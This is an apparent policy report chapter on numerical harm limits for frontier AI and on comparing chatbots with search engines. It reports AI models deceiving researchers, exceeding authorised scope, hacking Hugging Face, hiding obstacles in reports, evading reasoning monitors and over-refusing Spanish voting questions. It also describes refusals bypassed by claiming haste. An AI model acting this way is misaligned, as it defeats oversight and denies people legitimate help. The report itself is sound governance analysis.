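They estimate the harm from ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. They assume that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, and that half would succeed and cost 4 million dollars each, or 100 billion dollars in total. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, or 10 percent, and that 60 percent of those would succeed, resulting in 3,000 extra successful attacks and 12 billion dollars of added harm. The 60 percent comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated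 32-step attack on a corporate network in six runs out of ten.

This calculation assumes that existing criminals carry on as before. If they also used the model and reached 60 percent, all 55,000 attempts would do 132 billion dollars of damage, and the added harm would be 32 billion dollars instead of 12 billion.

Anterola and colleagues repeat the exercise for ten kinds of attack, from phishing to sabotage of power grids and similar systems, and get 67.9 billion dollars a year if anyone can use the model through a public API. They multiply this figure by a factor for the form of release. The factor is two for open weights, because users can copy the model and strip out its safeguards, and less than one for the other forms. The range in the last column comes from varying their estimate of worldwide cybercrime without AI, 500 billion dollars a year, between 100 billion and a trillion.

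| Form of release | Added harm per year, central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these sums with a reference level of one billion dollars, taken from California law. To get below it, a company would have to cut attackers' use of the model to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows. On their assumptions, public access is above the acceptable range, with or without filters, and internal use is clearly below it. Access for vetted customers could be acceptable only if independent audits confirmed that the identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards kept attackers out.

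Anterola and colleagues stress that all their inputs are illustrative assumptions and that nobody should base a release decision on them. They fitted the ten baseline figures to add up to 500 billion dollars. They also have no measurements to support the factors for release, such as the assumption that vetting cuts use by the least skilled attackers by a factor of a thousand. A second way of estimating the success rate for corporate attacks gives 8.4 percent instead of 60, and they do not resolve the difference.

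The reference level is a larger problem. In the California law, a billion dollars is the damage from a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small frauds. On the same assumptions, public access to a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add 49.9 billion dollars of harm. A yearly limit of one billion would therefore have kept models much weaker than Mythos Preview from the public. The estimate also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders. Anterola and colleagues find that even if defence cancelled three quarters of the harm from the most common crimes, the total would be 30.7 billion dollars, so this omission alone doesn't explain why the estimate for public access is so far above one billion.

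The table shows almost no harm from internal use because the model includes only harm from people who misuse AI. It leaves out harm from an agent that breaks into someone else's computer during testing, as happened in 2026. For open weights, filtered access and vetting, though, the method does show that a company would have to measure how many attackers still get through.

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a company to add safeguards once its model can complete the simulated network attack at all within a fixed computing budget, regardless of the dollar figures. To keep one lucky run from triggering the requirement, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the interval they chose, however, a single success puts the lower end above zero (about 0.25 percent for one success in ten), so one lucky run would still trigger it. A regulator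 who wanted to avoid this would have to set a minimum rate above zero.

They offer no number for biological weapons, which could kill the most people, because they consider the evidence too thin. Even a lot of help from AI with reading and planning may not matter much if an attacker still can't do the laboratory work, and few tests measure the later stages of an attack. The method gives its firmest figures for cybercrime, where there is plenty of experience.

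### The limits now in force

China has the most explicit numerical limits. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and kept the required rates from a 2024 technical document. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it ought to answer. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies rely on it when they register a chatbot with the authorities.

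The limit on false refusals means a chatbot that refused everything would fail. But the unacceptable answers include political ones, such as incitement to overthrow the state, as well as discrimination and invasions of privacy, so a high score measures political obedience as well as safety. The pass rate also gives every failure the same weight. A chatbot could fail on 100 questions in 1,000 and still pass, whether the failures were mild insults or something much worse.

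California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures, although the version legislators first passed in 2025 set the number of victims at 100.

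Neither figure is a ceiling on harm in the ordinary sense. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for identifying and managing such risks. Anterola and colleagues point out that the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a minimum standard shared by all companies. The definition also specifies 50 deaths without any equivalent of the one in 5,000 limit on likelihood that makes the British test for large accidents usable. A company therefore has to decide for itself how unlikely such a disaster must be before it can release a model.

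The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves even more to companies, which can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes the relevant measure. A company must divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The company decides where that tier begins.

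METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine had thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine had conditions for holding back a release and eight had conditions for stopping development. Most of the thresholds describe what a model can do, with little detail on how much harm would follow. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is closer to a limit on harm. It refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the company doesn't say how many deaths or dollars count as severe.

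Companies have a practical reason to set limits on a model's abilities rather than on harm, because they can test before release whether a model can break into a simulated network but can only count real break-ins afterwards. The drawback is that a model has the same abilities whether ten vetted firms or a billion people can use it, even though the expected harm differs.

Crossing a threshold usually leads to more safeguards and seldom to a ban. OpenAI's framework says it won't release a model at its "High" level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, so release depends largely on what counts as sufficient. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing, then offered the model to paying customers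 while restricting its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

Frameworks can also treat similar models differently. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two runs out of ten. OpenAI classed it as High and added safeguards and a special access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six runs out of ten, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It could still restrict the model, but its own rules didn't require it to.

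### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. According to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the two main concerns. The company doubted that the model would stay within its authorised limits or accurately report what it had done. When an agent has access to somebody's files and accounts, inaccurate reports make it much harder to catch the agent exceeding its limits.

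Beaumont reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns and that the company made the decision. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

When OpenAI held the model back, it described the kinds of behaviour that worried it but didn't give failure rates or say what rate it would have accepted. Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that the information released so far didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. He also warned that testing one agent at a time can miss the problem, because his group found that interacting agents can behave differently depending on how many there are. A failure rate that is tolerable for one agent could be much worse for a thousand working together.

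After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company built a test in which an agent gets an impossible or corrupted task and can either stop and ask for help or go beyond what it was authorised to do. Of the earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". Yet within a month of launching it, the company was holding back the next Astra because of doubts about whether that model would stay within its scope. A perfect score on one test evidently didn't show how a more persistent model in the same family would behave.

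OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out the report's main findings, which are mixed, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that the model had become less resistant in some areas to "jailbreaks", requests written to get round a model's safeguards, and responded by making it refuse more high-risk requests.

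Other results were better. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the failures to mention obstacles. Failing to mention a missing file is less serious than deliberately deceiving a researcher, so this fault may be much milder than the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. But without comparable results for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI fixed. The published results suggest that OpenAI required the new models to be roughly no worse overall than the model already on sale, rather than to stay within a fixed limit on harm. If each model only has to match the last one while agents take on more work, total harm can rise even though every release passes.

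GPT-6.2 Astra also reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biology and chemistry. It was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. As with GPT-6 Astra, the company responded with stronger safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter cyber safeguards might hamper some legitimate security research. Keeping harm under the limit could therefore make it harder for researchers to find and fix flaws.

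### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improve. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

The condition for release is about a safeguard, whereas OpenAI's worry about GPT-6.1 Astra was about the model's own behavior. Basing the condition on a safeguard makes sense for misuse. A filter lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is the part of expected harm a company can change most directly. The company can't control how many people want to attack a hospital or how much damage they would do.

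Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough. A filter can improve by stopping more attackers or by blocking fewer legitimate users, and a company losing sales has a reason to value blocking fewer. Both kinds of improvement matter after biologists' complaints about Fable 5's filters. To hold Anthropic to its condition, outsiders would need two rates, as in the Chinese standard: how often attackers get past the filters and how often the filters block harmless requests.

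### Companies mark their own work

OpenAI chose the tests for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran them, set the pass mark and decided that the model had failed. Seven weeks later it used the same process to pass GPT-6.2 Astra. Fazl Barez welcomed the first decision but told the Science Media Centre that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health at the University of Sheffield, wanted governments to lead in setting enforceable limits.

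A company's defenders can reply that it knows its model best and sometimes decides against its own commercial interest. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, and Anthropic has given up sales while its pause lasts. These decisions are evidence that companies can keep to voluntary limits. They are weaker evidence about the models that companies did release, because outsiders don't see the cases in which a company relaxed its standards or decided that a worrying result didn't matter.

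Outside testing is growing. The UK AI Security Institute reported misaligned behaviour in GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI included the findings in its system card. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants legislation to require them along with testing and audits. These evaluators could check whether a company ran its tests honestly and whether it changed the standard after seeing the results. Somebody also needs the authority to act on their findings, and some bills would let a government block a model.

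### Rivals can loosen a limit

Anthropic used to promise to pause if a model became too dangerous for the company's safeguards. Its February 2026 policy dropped the promise to pause on its own. It also removed the category for cyberattacks, for which the previous version had listed a worrying ability but no exact threshold. As Anterola and colleagues note, Anthropic now calls safety "a collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on several developers. Google DeepMind makes a similar point, and under its framework, OpenAI considers other companies' behaviour when judging how much risk a release would add.

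A sound argument supports this. If a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the public faces much the same risk from less careful firms, and the careful company loses its customers and influence. Some early supporters of these frameworks proposed escape clauses for this reason, and hoped that voluntary promises would lead to laws binding everyone.

But every company can use the same argument, pointing to the others to justify raising its own limit, and each new release then becomes a reason for the next. Critics of Anthropic's change said that a company can't claim to have made a commitment if it can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. People had relied on the old promise, some when choosing where to work.

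Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic held back its next models anyway. So a company can restrain itself without a written commitment, although outsiders could not have counted on it. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum, which would remove part of the competitive pressure because no company would lose customers by meeting a limit that its rivals also had to meet. They concede that no existing body has the powers to enforce one. The minimum would also have to cover open-weight models, or users who wanted fewer restrictions could download a rival's model.

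### Putting a number on deaths

SB 53 uses a number of deaths to decide which risks a developer must plan for, and it gives nobody permission to cause 49 deaths. But many people recoil from a rule that names such a number, because it seems to imply that the loss suffered by the families of the first 50 victims was acceptable. A company planning to stay under a threshold could also come to treat it as an allowance.

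A company that releases a model after "sufficiently" minimising a risk, without giving a number, has still accepted whatever risk is left, and the public has no figure to object to. Vague wording also makes a limit hard to apply. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It said that on a literal reading of the upper threshold, "many models already" gave significant help, and that this wasn't the risk it had meant to describe.

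However, a numerical limit is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Regulators can estimate yearly deaths in a factory from decades of accident records, but nobody has such records for AI-assisted attacks with biological weapons. The cyber estimates of Anterola and colleagues also show that changing one assumption can change the total greatly. A regulator who wrote their figure of 67.9 billion dollars into a rule would be making a guess legally binding. For rare disasters, it seems better to state the tolerable risk openly as an aim, then test a model's abilities to decide when it needs more protection.

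The British approach best answers the worry that a limit on harm becomes an allowance. Operating above the upper limit is unacceptable, and a business below it must still make every reduction in harm that is worth its cost. An AI company under such a rule couldn't defend an avoidable death by showing that its yearly total was low.

### Everyday harms

Limits written for catastrophes miss most of what goes wrong when ordinary people use chatbots. Suppose, for illustration, that bad replies contributed each week to one death for every million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 1.5 million users show such signs each week, so that would be about 78 deaths a year. That is more than the threshold in SB 53, but the deaths would occur one at a time and from a cause that the law's definition doesn't cover.

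Company frameworks have a similar gap. OpenAI's tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but the company stopped tracking persuasion when it revised the framework in April 2025. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights AI-made disinformation, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it reasonable to handle such misuse through OpenAI's terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Other companies include different risks. According to METR's comparison, Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation, while Cohere, which sells models to businesses, covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

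Defenders of a narrow framework usually argue that it keeps attention on irreversible disasters, and that companies handle everyday failures through ordinary testing and product updates. Companies do this work, as the published results on self-harm and child safety show. But those results generally come without a limit on failures, so a company can report that 6 percent of difficult conversations went wrong and still release the model without breaking a rule.

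Numerical limits work better for everyday harms than for catastrophes. A tester can't wait for enough biological attacks to estimate their rate, but can collect thousands of conversations about self-harm and have clinicians judge the replies. A regulator could set a maximum rate for bad replies and another for unhelpful refusals, and lower both as models improve. Disagreements among the clinicians would make the measured rate somewhat uncertain, so the regulator would have to publish how it settled them.

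## Comparing chatbots with search engines and other internet tools

A voter looking for the registration deadline can ask a chatbot or use a search engine. The chatbot may give the wrong date, but the search engine may also lead to a page that is two years old. Supporters of early release can use cases like this to argue that a chatbot's output is acceptable if it is no worse than what a web search returns.

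The argument has three premises: the same content is already available online, people who get it from a chatbot would otherwise have got it there, and the chatbot adds little of its own, whether through speed, skills that users lack, wider reach or stronger persuasion. If all three hold, the chatbot adds little risk beyond that of the tools people already had, and keeping it off the market would protect hardly anyone.

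Information that is "already available" online varies widely in how easy it is to use. A registration deadline is usually near the top of the search results, while the steps of a cyberattack may be scattered across forty technical papers that most people couldn't find or follow. A chatbot that collects and explains those papers lets more people use them.

It is also hard to know what people would have done without a chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a voter who used one because he did not have the time or desire to do the research he had done in the past. Without it, he might have done that research anyway or voted knowing less, and the added risk is different in each case.

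Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the chatbot adds little to the harm from existing tools. To call its output acceptable, a defender also has to assume that the existing harm is acceptable.

### The added-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating added risk, which they call marginal risk. They were writing about open weights and wanted to know how much these models add to the harm people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. They based the method on threat modelling, which computer security experts use to work out who might attack a system and how. Applied to scam emails, its six steps are:

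1. Describe the threat, including who would send the emails and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how much of this fraud already happens without the model.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily the defences could adapt, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

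The third step can change the answer a good deal. A spam filter can catch a scam email whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that doubles the number of scam emails won't necessarily double the number of victims.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They said the incomplete studies were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, though not necessarily wrong. An incomplete study doesn't show that the added risk is low either. A company could release its model on such evidence if it only had to answer proven objections, but not if it had to show that the model was safe.

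They then worked through two examples. The first was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made these with Photoshop long before generative AI, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the added risk considerable, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and many more people could then make such images, including those with no skill in photo editing.

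Their second example was the automated search for weaknesses in software, where in February 2024 they judged the added risk of open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, so the old rating is a poor guide to current models.

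Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. It has also had less effect on practice than one might expect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm an open model will eventually do, because other people can retrain it and weaken its safeguards.

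Comparing a new system with the old one is still useful in practice. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MARIA* that developers often can't measure how well either performs, because the outcomes come late, cost too much to check or never become known. People may treat the old system as safe simply because they have used it for years. A direct comparison can at least show whether the new one is worse.

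The comparison should give the increase in harm as a number of people, not just a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be a disaster, while the same rise in deaths from shark attacks would mean less than one extra death in most years.

### News and voting

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how chatbots answer questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sources, context and whether they separated fact from opinion. The EBU reported at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Sources were missing, misleading or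 wrongly credited in 31 percent, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems.

Gemini did much worse than the other chatbots, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of its sources, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study*. Journalists graded answers that the BBC and EBU collected in June and July 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models.

The journalists graded only AI answers, so the 45 percent figure can't show whether a chatbot is worse than a search engine. Some of the faults wouldn't arise in the same form on a page of links. For example, a search engine doesn't usually credit a BBC article to Reuters, because the link leads to the article itself. But a search can also easily turn up a false story. A chatbot that garbles a broadcaster's reporting is worse for someone who would otherwise have read the broadcaster's website, but it may be better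 for someone who would otherwise have believed a rumour from a friend's post.

The number of people affected is growing. One in five people in Britain now uses AI to get news, according to an Ofcom survey covered in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026). The Reuters Institute's international survey puts the use of chatbots for news at 10 percent, according to *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026).

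Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on questions that voters ask. Its report, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), covers 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

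McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its API, where some safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar.

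This test also left out ordinary search results. Two of the seven products, AI Overviews and AI Mode, are part of Google's search page, but both write their own answers. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which use the words people type into a search engine, so they could have run the same words through a plain search and checked how often the state's official election site came first. States United (2026), a group that works on elections, found that the products directed voters to the official site in fewer than half of nearly 1,000 answers from autumn 2025 and the following winter.

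Grading pages of links would still not measure what people do with them. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot and a search engine each give a misleading first impression to 59 voters in every thousand. If a quarter of those using the chatbot open a source that corrects the mistake, about 44 remain misled. If half of those using the search engine do so, about 30 remain misled. The chatbot would then leave about 50% more voters misled, even though both tools have the same error rate.

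Other tests give a wide range of error rates. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions, and nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the rating company NewsGuard found chatbots repeating false claims in 35 percent of answers to news questions in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. States United, by contrast, found accuracy improving. These groups asked different questions and counted different faults, so their figures together don't show a trend, and a high error rate doesn't mean a search engine would have done better.

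Test results also go out of date quickly. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test in which experts judged about half of the answers inaccurate. In one of them, Meta's Llama 2 wrongly wrote that Californians could vote by text message. Someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine in late 2026 is unlikely to be using Llama 2.

Search engines keep changing too. CyberScoop reports that in February 2026, between two rounds of a study, Google's AI search stopped writing summaries for election questions asked in a private browser window and began giving only links. Chatbots have also changed. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes ChatGPT as able to search the web and link to its sources. To compare a chatbot with a search engine, a researcher now has to turn off the AI parts of the search page, so the results apply to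 a product that fewer and fewer people see.

### Health

People looked up their symptoms online long before chatbots existed, often with poor results. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reviews this history. Health information on the web is often fragmented, inconsistent and hard for a layperson to judge. Search results can also list severe but unlikely illnesses first, which makes anxious people more anxious. A chatbot can combine the information into one explanation, answer further questions and take into account what users say about their own case. Users like these features, but a clear explanation can still lead them to the wrong decision.

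Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, gave a commercial model descriptions of symptoms in Japanese and had it choose one of ten actions, from watching and waiting to calling an ambulance. The test used 24 mild, 24 intermediate and 24 urgent cases. The model repeatedly recommended too little care for the urgent cases. Removing nearly all the randomness from its replies made them more repeatable but did not eliminate this error.

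Harada used invented patients and had no comparison group using search engines. Someone with chest pain who reads three websites may also decide to wait until morning. Real patients might also leave out the symptom that matters or ignore good advice, and a test of the model alone can't detect either problem. To compare the tools properly, researchers have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or their usual sources, give everyone the same symptoms to assess, and count how many choose the right action.

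### Suicide and self-harm

Most search engines put a helpline above the results when someone asks about suicide. The results may include a hospital's advice page and a forum where people discuss methods. The search engine shows much the same page to everyone who types those words, and it can't detect that a person has been growing more desperate for an hour.

A chatbot can, at least in principle, notice that a user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. It can decline to give a method, ask whether the person is safe and keep talking. But published results suggest that it is least reliable when such conversations continue. In Anthropic's difficult tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 failed much more often in longer conversations than on single requests.

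A comparison based on single questions would make the chatbot look safer than it is. Researchers could put one question about suicide to both tools, grade the responses and find the chatbot safer, but they would have tested only the behaviour that most resembles a search and missed what a chatbot does that a search engine doesn't.

OpenAI's figures on hard conversations about self-harm compare an updated model with the previous one. They are good evidence that the model improved, but they can't show whether a person in crisis would have been safer with a search engine or no tool.

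### Biological weapons

Researchers in this field often run uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with ordinary resources and another attempts it with those resources plus an AI model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. When the ordinary resource is the internet, the study directly tests the added-risk argument.

Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which using a language model didn't significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with using the internet alone. They add that information might not be the main obstacle for an attacker, and that intervening at later stages could be more effective.

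These results support the premise that the content was already available, but only for the models of that time. Anthropic's judgement that its September 2026 model could meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon concerns skill as well as information. Someone with every relevant paper may still not know why an experiment failed, and a chatbot can suggest the cause and what to try next. A study of this effect has to measure what people manage to do, because a quiz on what they know could miss it.

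When a small study finds no significant difference, the results can still fit anything from no help to a great deal of help from the chatbot. For a weapon that could kill thousands, a regulator needs to know how large an effect the study could have missed.

### Persuasion

A search engine mostly shows people arguments that somebody else has written, while a chatbot writes its own, can tailor them to the user and can answer each objection. Chatbots may therefore add something to persuasion, but how much depends on whether people actually change their minds.

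During the midterm campaign, NPR reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR got around most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative, but none did for the independent.

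OpenAI replied that the test was designed to draw out a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that in one week of September, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude. Both points concern how often voters ask chatbots for this kind of advice. The test also wasn't meant to show that a list changes anyone's vote, and people who have already told a chatbot their politics may just get a list of candidates who match the views they already held.

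An experiment on persuasion needs to measure people's opinions before and after they use a chatbot, and compare them with a group that reads search results for the same length of time. It should also record whether people's beliefs became more accurate, because a chatbot that can talk people into false beliefs may also be able to talk them out of false beliefs. If researchers counted every change of mind as harm, they would count such corrections against the chatbot.

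### How a conversation differs from a list of links

If three search results give one registration deadline and a fourth gives another, the reader can see that something is wrong. A chatbot may read all four pages and confidently give a single date. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that experts warn people may not check claims that sound so authoritative. The BBC/EBU guide to common faults includes an over-confident tone and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear.

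Chatbot conversations are also private. Any election official can find a wrong deadline on a website and complain, but if a chatbot gives one to a single voter, probably nobody else will see it. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that answers may also depend on who is asking, although the researchers behind that work said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

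Search engines and chatbots both learn a great deal about their users, but only chatbots seem to sympathise with them. People type things into a chatbot that they wouldn't tell a friend, and it replies as a friend might. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) argues that this makes the risk to privacy greater than on social media. A social network has to guess from someone's clicks that they are vulnerable, whereas a chatbot's users often say so. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for ethics in machine learning, asks what advertisements a chatbot will show to someone who has just revealed a secret.

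The comparison with search engines fails when a system acts on the user's behalf. A search engine can only show someone how to delete files, but an agent can delete them itself and may delete the wrong ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without AI from historical rates, past cases and expert opinion, then estimates how much AI adds. It notes that no such baseline exists for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, there was no earlier rate of break-ins by search engines to use as a baseline.

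### What chatbots can do better

Some of these differences help the user. Search engines have always been hardest to use for people who don't yet know what to ask. Someone who doesn't understand a page about mail voting can only search again, perhaps with the wrong words. They can tell a chatbot that they have just moved house, ask whether the rule still applies, and get another explanation if they say the answer doesn't make sense.

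A company can also correct a chatbot for all its users at once. After the midterm test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions. A search engine can move a bad page down the results or remove the link, but people can still reach the page another way.

Refusing to answer is also an advantage when a search would return instructions for hurting somebody. But chatbots refuse legitimate questions as well, and this affects some users more than others. In the midterm test, Innovating for the Public Good found that 32 percent of Spanish questions about voting ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. A plain search might well have given a Spanish speaker the missing answer. Any count of the harm chatbots add should include that loss, and should credit them for the people who got an answer they would never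 have found by searching.

### Choosing the baseline

The result of any comparison depends on the baseline, the situation without the new system. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of company policies by the research group GovAI, lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year and the company's own previous model. A chatbot released in December 2026 could look dangerous compared with the web of 2022 but harmless compared with a chatbot released a month earlier.

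*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. AI companies don't consistently say which they use, according to the paper. Anterola and colleagues found the same inconsistency in rules about cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's two thresholds specify no comparison.

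A post-AI baseline is a problem because it moves with every release. Suppose criminals using only search engines carry out 100 successful attacks a year, a regulator allows each new model to raise that number by up to 5 percent over the previous model, and every company uses the full allowance.

| Release | Attacks per year | Increase over the previous model | Increase over search engines alone |
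|---|---|---|---|
| First | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| Fifth | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| Tenth | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| Twentieth | 265 | 5% | 165% |

Every model passes, but by the twentieth release the number of attacks has more than doubled. Twenty releases would take less than four years at a rate of one every ten weeks, which is how long Anthropic took to replace Fable 5.1. If the regulator had measured the 5 percent against search engines alone, the second release would have failed.

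The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating. It proposes first setting a stable limit on tolerable risk, then judging each increase against that limit. In the example, a fixed limit of 120 attacks a year would stop the fourth release, however little that release added.

Competitors make the problem worse. According to GovAI, some companies' frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns about counting models that rivals are only expected to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

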